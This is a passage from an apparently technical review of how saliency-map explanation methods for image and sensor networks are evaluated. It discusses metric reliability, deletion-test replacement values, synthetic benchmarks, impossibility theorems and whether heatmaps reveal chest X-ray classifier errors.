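The reliability score is the average of the four. Klotz and colleagues computed it on 512 images from each collection. The last column below shows Hedström and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for the metrics both groups tested.

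| Metric | Family | Satellite images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Average Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 | |
| MPRT | Randomisation | 0.68 | |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 | |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 | |
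| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Localisation | 0.52 | |
| Top-K Intersection | Localisation | 0.51 | |

The scale's useful range is narrower than 0 to 1. A metric that always returned the same number would score 1 for similarity, 0 for difference, 1 for stable ranking and 0 for getting worse, an average of 0.50. The two localisation metrics score only slightly higher, as expected if they often return 1 whatever the map shows. Even a good metric will often score only 0.5 for similarity, and so 0.88 overall, because p-values average about one half when two sets of scores differ only by chance. The Local Lipschitz Estimate's 0.79 is therefore close to the practical maximum.

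Localisation was also weak on photographs, with 0.54 for the pointing game and 0.58 for Relevance Mass Accuracy. Of the four metrics that both groups tested, two were more reliable on satellite images, one was less reliable and one was the same. The comparison is rough because the networks and explanation methods also differed, but it gives little support to the idea that metrics generally become less reliable on satellite data.

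The faithfulness results also have a problem. On BigEarthNet, IROF scored 1.0 for difference after disruptive perturbations but 0.01 for getting worse. By Hedström and colleagues' definition, 1.0 means that the scores changed clearly. Klotz and colleagues interpret it as no change, although they interpret low values on the same criterion as no change for the localisation metrics. Together, the two figures mean that IROF almost always rated explanations of a disrupted prediction more highly than the originals. Disruption may have made the networks' predictions more fragile, so that they collapsed sooner when segments were removed. The software may also have compared the scores in the wrong direction, in which case IROF is much more reliable than its score of 0.60 suggests.

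Klotz and colleagues stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 5 kilograms too high is reliable but inaccurate. They nevertheless recommend robustness and randomisation metrics because they are reliable, although neither type directly measures whether a map shows what the network used.

### When random numbers win

Klotz and colleagues included maps of random numbers in their comparison of explanation methods. A useful metric should rank these last. The table gives the random maps' score, then the best real method's score, all rescaled so that higher is better.

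| Metric | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Average Sensitivity | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| Top-K Intersection | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.48 |
| IROF | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.62 |

Random Logit gives good scores to maps that differ between classes, so random maps also score well. The test can detect a method that draws the same outline for every class, but it can't distinguish a class-specific explanation from noise.

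The result for Average Sensitivity is harder to explain. Klotz and colleagues say that random maps change by a stable amount on average, but a stable change need not be small. Two random maps with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by an average of a third per pixel. The cause may be scale. The metric divides the change in the map by the magnitude of the image instead of the magnitude of the map, so methods that produce maps with larger values look less stable.

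Random maps scored higher than LIME on all three collections even under the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the most reliable metric. They also scored at least as well as LIME on the randomisation test for each collection, although they should fail it because they don't depend on the network's weights. Random maps came last on both faithfulness metrics for every collection, even though those metrics were only moderately reliable.

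Subtracting the random result makes the scores easier to interpret. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) scored explanations relative to a random map for all five families. Their networks identified the decade of a simulated temperature map. Integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad matched them on robustness and did better on randomisation, but worse on faithfulness and complexity.

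Because of such trade-offs, the overall winner depends on how much weight each family of metrics gets. Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it had the highest average, both over all the metrics and over the most reliable metric from each family. On IROF, however, the five methods' averages ranged only from 0.58 to 0.61. Grad-CAM's lead therefore comes more from how stable, concentrated and well placed its maps are than from how faithful they are.

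### Removing the least important regions first

On BigEarthNet, Klotz and colleagues also ran IROF in reverse order, and varied the value that it put in place of the removed regions.

| Replacement value | Order of removal | Reliability of IROF |
|---|---|---|
| Random uniform values | Most important first | 0.58 |
| Black | Most important first | 0.61 |
| Mean | Most important first | 0.64 |
| Mean | Least important first | 0.75 |

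Replacing black with the mean added 0.03, and reversing the order added another 0.11. Klotz and colleagues argue that the usual order works badly when a class covers most of the scene, because of redundancy. Reversing the order also reverses the meaning of the score, since a faithful map should now keep confidence high for as long as possible. Klotz and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the reliability check to match. If they didn't, part of the gain may come from the change of direction.

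With 90% of the pixels in one farmland image removed, the network's confidence was 0.31 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.72 when the least important were. Both cases use the same amount of filler, so the gap suggests that the ranking contains real information, which neither figure could show alone.

The two orders also correspond to different ideas of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several definitions, including two that apply to a selected region $R$. With $s$ for the model's score, $x^{R}$ for the input with only $R$ left and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without $R$, they are

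$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the highlighted region is enough for the prediction by itself, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on that region. Suppose a scene has two similar fields, either of which is enough for the label "farmland", and a map highlights only one. The map scores 0 on both measures, which is perfect for sufficiency and the worst possible result for comprehensiveness, and both scores describe the network correctly.

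Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two definitions, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of definition must be justified by the setting. For satellite scenes, the first two usually disagree because of redundancy, so reporting both numbers is more informative than averaging them.

### What the test puts in place of a pixel

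In the flood study, the network mistook regions filled with noise for water, which invalidated the usual deletion test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used breast MRI to measure the effect of replacing parts of an image. Their network is a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It divides each slice of the scan into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Blocking attention to a patch removes it without the need for a replacement value.

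Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches from 116 test scans in the orders given by seven explanation methods and in random order. They scored each order by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real value | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.008 |
| White, far above any real value | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
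| Lowest value in the image | 0.323 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM appears no better than chance when the test uses black patches, but clearly better when it uses attention masking. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two tests, and almost all the difference comes from the random order's score. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to out-of-distribution artefacts. Black patches seem to disrupt the network wherever they are, so even a random order quickly destroys its confidence, leaving no room for a good map to do better.

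Most of the improvement comes from changing a setting so that the test uses the lowest value in the image. That value would also look black on a screen, but it occurs in the scan, whereas the "black" in the first row was ten standard deviations below the average. Attention masking added a little more improvement, but it works only for networks that can ignore a patch.

In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two under all four replacements, with nearly equal scores, but how far they were from chance varied. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The network was also right on only 57% of scans. Faithfulness can still be tested on such a network, but a better one might give different results.

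Rankings changed more in a study of sensor recordings. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) tested seven explanation methods with 16 kinds of replacement. They replaced more and more of the highest-scoring points, up to three quarters of the recording, and counted how many predictions changed. On FordA, a set of 3,601 recordings, occlusion ranked first when zeros replaced single points, with 2,029 changes. When unusually low values replaced whole stretches, plain gradients ranked first with 2,088 changes, compared with 1,639 for occlusion.

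In this test, all 54 results with single-point replacement for the six methods other than occlusion fell between 1,743 and 1,746, whatever the method or replacement value. These counts are close to half the recordings in FordA, which has two classes. The network probably assigns every heavily altered recording to the same class, so the test counts the recordings that started in the other class instead of measuring the quality of the maps. Schlegel and Keim recommend combining several replacements. That guards against relying on one bad choice, but if most of the replacements trigger the network's default answer, the average would still reveal little about the maps.

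Deletion tests need a further change for multispectral images, because deleting a whole pixel can't test whether a map identifies the right band. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, deleted one band in one grid cell at a time, which gives 832 features to rank for 13 bands and a grid of 8 by 8 cells. They tried replacing the deleted values with the band's mean and with zero, and their own method gave the best results with both replacements on all three of their data sets.

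That method has an advantage in this test because it divides credit among the bands of one cell while leaving the rest of the image intact, which is close to what the first deletions do. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the highest-ranked bands matched established physical indices, such as the Normalized Burn Ratio for burn scars. This is a sensible way to check whether a network has learned known physics, but it measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, since a faithful map of a network that had learned a shortcut would fail.

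### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Medical studies often judge heatmaps by their overlap with a lesion. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether better overlap also means better faithfulness. They trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI slices of 233 patients. Some networks received ordinary training, while others were also trained to make the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Neither kind of training used the tumour outlines.

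| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency goal | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Consistency |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Consistency |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Consistency |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Consistency |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

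Both localisation measures improved, while the three faithfulness measures gave conflicting results. Akter and colleagues trained with only one random seed, and the differences in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between the five groups of patients they used for testing. The results show that better localisation was no evidence of better faithfulness, but they don't show that faithfulness stayed the same.

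Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network can predict the tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour, such as which slice the radiologist selected. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were right more than 94% of the time, but the map's brightest pixel was inside the tumour in less than 13% of cases. Those maps may be poor, or they may correctly show that the networks used the surrounding anatomy. If they are correct, a training method that moved the highlight onto the tumour without changing what the networks used would improve the localisation score while hiding their reliance on the surrounding anatomy.

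The extra goal changes the network as well as its maps, so the retrained networks may actually rely more on the tumour. Deletion and insertion scores can't settle this, because they compare maps of two different networks, each of which reacts differently to missing pixels. A more direct test would be to replace the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and compare how much confidence each network loses.

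### Benchmarks with a planted answer

A synthetic benchmark avoids human labels by generating data from a rule whose correct attributions are known. For the simulated EEG recordings, researchers marked where they had placed a signal. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes went further and specified how much every input contributes (*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, 2022).

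They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and with the same correlations between places as real observations. Temperatures are departures from normal, so zero means an average month. The quantity to predict, which stands for some feature of a regional climate, is a sum of separate contributions:

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}),\qquad C_i(0)=0.$$

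Each $C_i$ consists of straight segments with different slopes, so warm and cold water can have unequal effects. With a baseline of zero, the correct credit for point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 maps and explained its predictions on the other 100,000. The network accounted for just over 99% of the variance in the test data, compared with 65% for a linear model.

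Integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion of single points and the standard form of LRP all produced maps that correlated with the planted answer at about 0.8 on average. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored close to zero because they measure how sensitive the output is to a change in each point, not how much the point contributes. If a point with temperature $x_i$ contributes $2x_i$, then at a temperature of −1 the gradient is +2 but the contribution is −2. Another form of LRP, which uses only positive signals inside the network, highlighted regions with negative contributions as though they were positive, an error that a viewer without the planted answer could easily have missed.

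The main objection to such benchmarks is that the network may not have learned the planted rule. Hedström and colleagues make this point about artificial data in general, and Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their network only approximates $F$. Accurate predictions are a weak safeguard when inputs are correlated. Suppose two neighbouring points have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the planted rule uses only the first. A network that averages the two makes an error with variance

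$$\mathrm{Var}\left(x_1-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)=\frac{1-0.98}{2}=0.01,$$

so it still explains 99% of the variance. A faithful explanation of this network divides the credit between the points, and the benchmark marks it as wrong.

Apart from small numerical errors, the missing 0.2 in this benchmark comes from the gap between the network and the planted rule $F$. Setting one point to zero lowers the output of $F$ by exactly $C_i(x_i)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same answer, because the integral of each slope recovers the contribution. Both methods would therefore get a perfect score if the network had learned $F$ exactly, so their shortfall is not evidence against them.

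Explaining $F$ directly would close that gap, but occlusion, integrated gradients and SHAP would then all score 1, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish them. It would need a rule in which inputs interact, such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$. Integrated gradients and SHAP give different attributions for that rule, so someone would have to decide which to treat as correct.

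## Are the failures specific to sensor data, or do photographs show them as well?

The case for adapting explanation methods to sensor data rests on four claims:

1. The methods make assumptions about their input.
2. Sensor data break those assumptions.
3. A map is unfaithful when its method's assumptions fail.
4. Changing the method to suit the sensor makes the map faithful again.

The argument that these failures are specific to sensor data also assumes that the maps are more faithful for photographs. If maps of photographs are just as unfaithful, a bad map of a radar image may have nothing to do with radar.

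Some of the methods' assumptions concern the network rather than the type of image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes occlusion as an estimate of a patch's Shapley value that uses only one combination of features, the one in which everything else is present. It calls this estimate unbiased when the pixels in the patch are independent of those outside. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent in photographs, so photographs fail this condition too. Even when features are independent, occlusion can differ from the Shapley value. If a model outputs $x_1x_2$, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, although each has a Shapley value of ½. This difference comes from how the model combines the features, regardless of which instrument recorded them.

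Speckle and the physical meaning of dark pixels are clear cases of sensor data breaking an assumption. Redundancy, which made farmland hard to explain, is a less clear case because photographs are also highly redundant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with a constant value and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for complete photographs. The remaining pixels were scattered over the whole picture, so this result shows redundancy between neighbouring pixels. Two similar fields on either side of a road are redundant in a different way, because a network can still recognise farmland when one of them is removed completely.

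### What tests on photographs found

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied the randomisation test to ImageNet and to small images of digits and clothes in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights became random. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

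The signed scores from integrated gradients lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The integrated gradients maps of a network trained this way on digits still showed the digit, and an analyst could easily have accepted them as explanations.

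Later work made these results harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps of random noise easily score well, and that a map can score well for changing even when the new weights barely affect the network's output. Grad-CAM's pass is therefore weak evidence in its favour. The same applies to DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, whose maps also changed when *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized the weights.

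Hooker and colleagues tested whether maps find informative pixels better than random selection does. Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains five new networks and measures their accuracy. Deleting the pixels a good map scores highest should lower accuracy faster than deleting random ones. Retraining is needed because deletion also makes the images unfamiliar to the network, which itself lowers accuracy. When a random 90% of pixels were deleted, a network that had never seen such images reached 0.5% accuracy and retrained networks reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input. On photographs of objects, birds and food, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion or a simple edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients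 over noisy copies of the image, did far better.

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP weren't part of that experiment. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With a SHAP variant called DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, but its smooth maps may have helped, since smoothing another method's maps raised that method to the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness. Removing the pixels marked by a smooth map deletes whole patches, while a scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels that carry nearly the same information. Because the benchmark retrains the network, a poor score doesn't prove that a map misdescribed the original network.

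Explanation methods also disagree with one another on photographs, as they do on ECGs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP.

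Neither figure shows which maps are right. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit nearly the same regression, and Krishna and colleagues gave both methods the same image regions, taken from existing outlines of the objects. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contribution, so their maps can differ even when both are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. This makes a user's choice of method matter less, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

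These studies suggest that maps can be unfaithful even when the input is a photograph. A method with such general faults could still do worse on radar if the data break one of its assumptions.

### Photographs need the right settings too

Adaptation usually means changing settings such as the fill value or the shape of the regions. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how much such settings matter on photographs. They split methods like LIME and SHAP into steps, recombined the steps into more than 300 variants, and used these to explain three networks' predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored each variant by the average class probability when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first, so a higher score is better.

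| Regions | LIME's formula | SHAP's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one score per square | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Superpixels, one score per superpixel | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| Superpixels, blended into a score per pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 |

Replacing the grid with superpixels changed the score far more than switching formulas did, and the choice of altered images changed it even more. With thousands of runs per photograph, SHAP's formula scored 24.0 when each region had an even chance of removal, but 18.8 with a scheme modelled on Kernel SHAP's default, which starts with nearly full and nearly empty images. The SHAP scores may understate the real method's performance, because the printed formula multiplies both sides of the regression by the Kernel SHAP weight. A least-squares fit needs the square root of that weight, so the nearly full and nearly empty images may have counted too much.

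The formula does matter when there are few runs. With 50 random images, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8, while two methods that average the outputs scored 16.0. The regression in LIME and SHAP has 50 unknowns, one for each of the grid's 49 squares plus a constant. With only 50 measurements, it can fit all the chance variation in the sample.

These results support the claim that changing the settings can improve an explanation. They also show that photographs need tuning, and that default settings can work poorly even on the kind of images they were developed for. So if superpixels or a new sampling scheme improve a radar map, that doesn't by itself show that radar caused the original problem.

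Even SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two winners in remove-and-retrain, depends heavily on a setting. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analysed how a network's output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. Gradients exaggerate fast fluctuations, and averaging over noise suppresses them. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the method weights fluctuations of frequency $\omega$ by

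$$\|\omega\|^2e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}.$$

This weight peaks at a frequency of about $0.11/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the peak frequency. If the output responds to one pixel with small, rapid fluctuations and to another with a large, slow swing, the first pixel can score higher at a small $\sigma$ and the second at a large $\sigma$. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can occur, and their maps of ImageNet photographs change visibly with $\sigma$.

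### A theorem that covers every kind of data

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can reveal how a model behaves near a given input. For example, a user might want to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray at all.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

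The theorem requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. An example with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 shows why the theorem holds. Both models follow straight lines between the listed points.

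| Feature value | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 (input) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.5 for both models, even though raising the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, so the score can't be used to tell the models apart. Linearity extends the example to many features, because adding separate terms for the others leaves this score unchanged.

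Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two local behaviours. Any rule that uses the scores to decide between them therefore satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst rates of correct answers for models with the first behaviour and models with the second. A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem doesn't depend on the kind of data. Filling a radar patch with the average value of dry land instead of black changes the scores, but the new baseline fails for another pair of models. No baseline outside the neighbourhood can therefore guarantee a right answer to this type of question. Adaptation might still help with the networks people actually train, because the theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models.

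Bilodeau and colleagues provide some evidence about less extreme cases. For random models of the form $ax^n-x$, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also tested networks trained on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs, where SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. That experiment tested changes to single pixels, which barely affect an image network. It is weaker evidence about heatmaps of whole regions, and its version of LIME used noisy pixels instead of superpixels.

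Several things remain possible. Grad-CAM isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. SHAP can still describe a difference from a baseline, as when the climate network's output rose from 14.1°C to 15.4°C. Plain gradients answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user can simply run the model many times. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials detect a real effect with probability of at least

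$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs find an effect 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can vary separately, the number rises to roughly 20,000, so this approach suits a specific suspicion better than a search of the whole image.

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If two radar channels carry the same information, one trained network may rely more on the first and another on the second, so a fixed ranking will be wrong for one of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average suits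 a scientist studying the data, but a developer debugging one network needs that network's own ranking, even if another training run would reverse it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also correlated, so this problem isn't specific to sensors either.

### Three responses to the evidence

Researchers who favour adaptation point to specific errors. Klotz and colleagues, for example, object that a black patch doesn't represent absence in a satellite image. The strongest reply is that the methods also fail on photographs, so correcting the patch may still leave an unfaithful map. Even so, if a flood network mistakes the black patch for water, the explanation contains an avoidable error.

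Others conclude that post-hoc explanations are unreliable everywhere and that people should use models whose reasoning is visible by design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view for high-stakes decisions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to be interpretable patch by patch. The paper treats the fact that the classifier's maps change when its weights are randomized as a sign that they show what the model uses. Random noise can pass that test too, so the model's design is a stronger argument for it than the test result.

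Pihlgren and Främling reply that interpretable designs don't help with the many opaque models already in use, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate. Another objection, for sensor data, is that an interpretable design shows what the model computes but not what the measurements mean physically. For example, the noise-cancelling model $f=x_1-x_2$ is completely transparent, but a scientist could still misread its second weight.

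A more permissive view accepts a standard method if it passes tests on the data at hand. Klotz and colleagues also take this view, because they use the most reliable metrics to choose a method. The best objection is that the tests have their own faults, as the success of random maps shows, and may not predict whether a map helps anyone. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), three faithfulness metrics predicted practical usefulness poorly. Attribution maps didn't help people on ImageNet but did on two other image collections, so a result on one set of images may not carry over to another. The permissive view therefore works best when the test resembles the intended use. For example, someone worried that a diagnosis depends on a hospital label can alter the label and see whether the diagnosis changes.

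### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing a poor radar map with a good photographic one can't settle the dispute, because the networks and tasks usually differ too. A matched experiment would use photographs and radar images of the same places, with the same labels, network design, explanation methods and metrics. The networks should be about equally accurate, and researchers should spend as much effort tuning the methods for photographs as for radar. With $s$ for a faithfulness score relative to a random map, the key quantity is the extra benefit of adaptation on radar:

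$$(s_{\text{radar, adapted}}-s_{\text{radar, default}})-(s_{\text{photo, tuned}}-s_{\text{photo, default}}).$$

| If the main cause is | Default maps of photographs | Default maps of radar | Benefit of changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions that radar breaks | Good | Poor | Large on radar, small on photographs |
| Settings that need tuning on any data | Poor | Poor | Large on both |
| Faults in the methods themselves | Poor | Poor | Small on both |

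Each deletion test would need to replace the deleted pixels with realistic values, because black patches nearly hid the difference between Grad-CAM and chance when Poolpol and colleagues tested breast MRI. An easier version would retrain the network on photographs multiplied by artificial speckle, which would isolate one property of radar and leave the scene unchanged.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) carried out part of this experiment in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They compared 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, using the same three network designs on ImageNet, aerial images and retinal scans from optical coherence tomography, which builds cross-sections from reflected light and produces speckle much as radar does. The ranking of methods differed little between image collections, but much more between flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds.

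Stable rankings are evidence against the idea that each sensor needs its own method, but they don't show whether the methods fail more on sensor data, because the order could stay the same even if every method did worse on retinal scans. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also already near the bottom, with median faithfulness ranks of 16 and 15 out of 17 across the three image collections, so their ranks could hardly drop further. Klein and colleagues tuned the methods for each collection by eye, so their results don't show how well the default settings work.

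*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) reports scores instead of ranks for one network design on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets. The table gives the correlation (higher is better) between the importance a map assigns to groups of pixels and the effect of removing them.

| Method | Photographs | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Tissue samples |
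|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the three methods, scores on photographs are lower than on blood cells and skin lesions and slightly higher than on tissue samples, so photographs have no general advantage. The best method also differs, with DeepLIFT scoring highest on photographs and plain gradients on blood cells. However, the tasks differ in difficulty, and the medical images come from microscopes and cameras that record visible light, so they lack the speckle, phase and geometry that make radar different.

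## What should be checked before anyone relies on an explanation?

A heatmap often appears beside a prediction as a safeguard, so that a doctor or analyst will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. Deletion and randomisation tests can't show whether this safeguard works, because they compare the map with the network and not with the network's mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared maps with a network's mistakes on chest X-rays.

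### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on X-rays from three sites: NIH, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one X-ray showed one possible finding, such as an enlarged heart. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings that the models flagged were wrong, so a working alarm would have had many errors to detect.

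To score a map without judging it by eye, they measured how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

$E$ is 1 for a map spread evenly over the image. If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5.

For each signal, the table gives the chance that a random correct flag from DenseNet-121 scores higher than a random wrong one, so a useless signal would get 0.5. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and the threshold for raising a flag. The LIME figures come from smaller samples.

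| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Concentration of the LIME map | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps scored between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. The maps also located findings poorly. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined area at a rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists who marked a single point.

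A map's concentration is a weak signal of error, and it added little when Chapagai and colleagues combined it with stronger signals. They used half of the NIH test patients to fit a formula that predicts errors from confidence and from how much the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored, then added the map's concentration. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain in error detection above 0.011 for either model at any site. In Hanoi, adding concentration worsened error detection for DenseNet-121 by 0.023.

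It did harm there because the formula had learned at NIH that concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right. The NIH effect is weak, since the interval around 0.484 runs from 0.468 to 0.502, and the transformer showed no such pattern. Chapagai and colleagues call the change a reversal and think much of it comes from the mix of cases. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and flags for nodules always have diffuse ones. At one hospital 30% of the heart flags and 40% of the nodule flags are correct, and at another the figures are 60% and 30%. Within each finding, concentration doesn't help separate correct flags from wrong ones. But with equal numbers of the two flags, it would score 0.45 at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second. Whatever caused the reversal, an alarm that applies one rule to all findings would fail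 in this way.

The map helped detect findings that the models had missed when the formula was refitted with labels from the new site. Detection of these findings improved by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. Detection of wrong flags didn't improve in any of the four.

The result is limited because Chapagai and colleagues trained each model only once, did not show the maps to radiologists, and tested only one summary of the maps. Another summary might carry more information.

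### Why the map adds so little to the score

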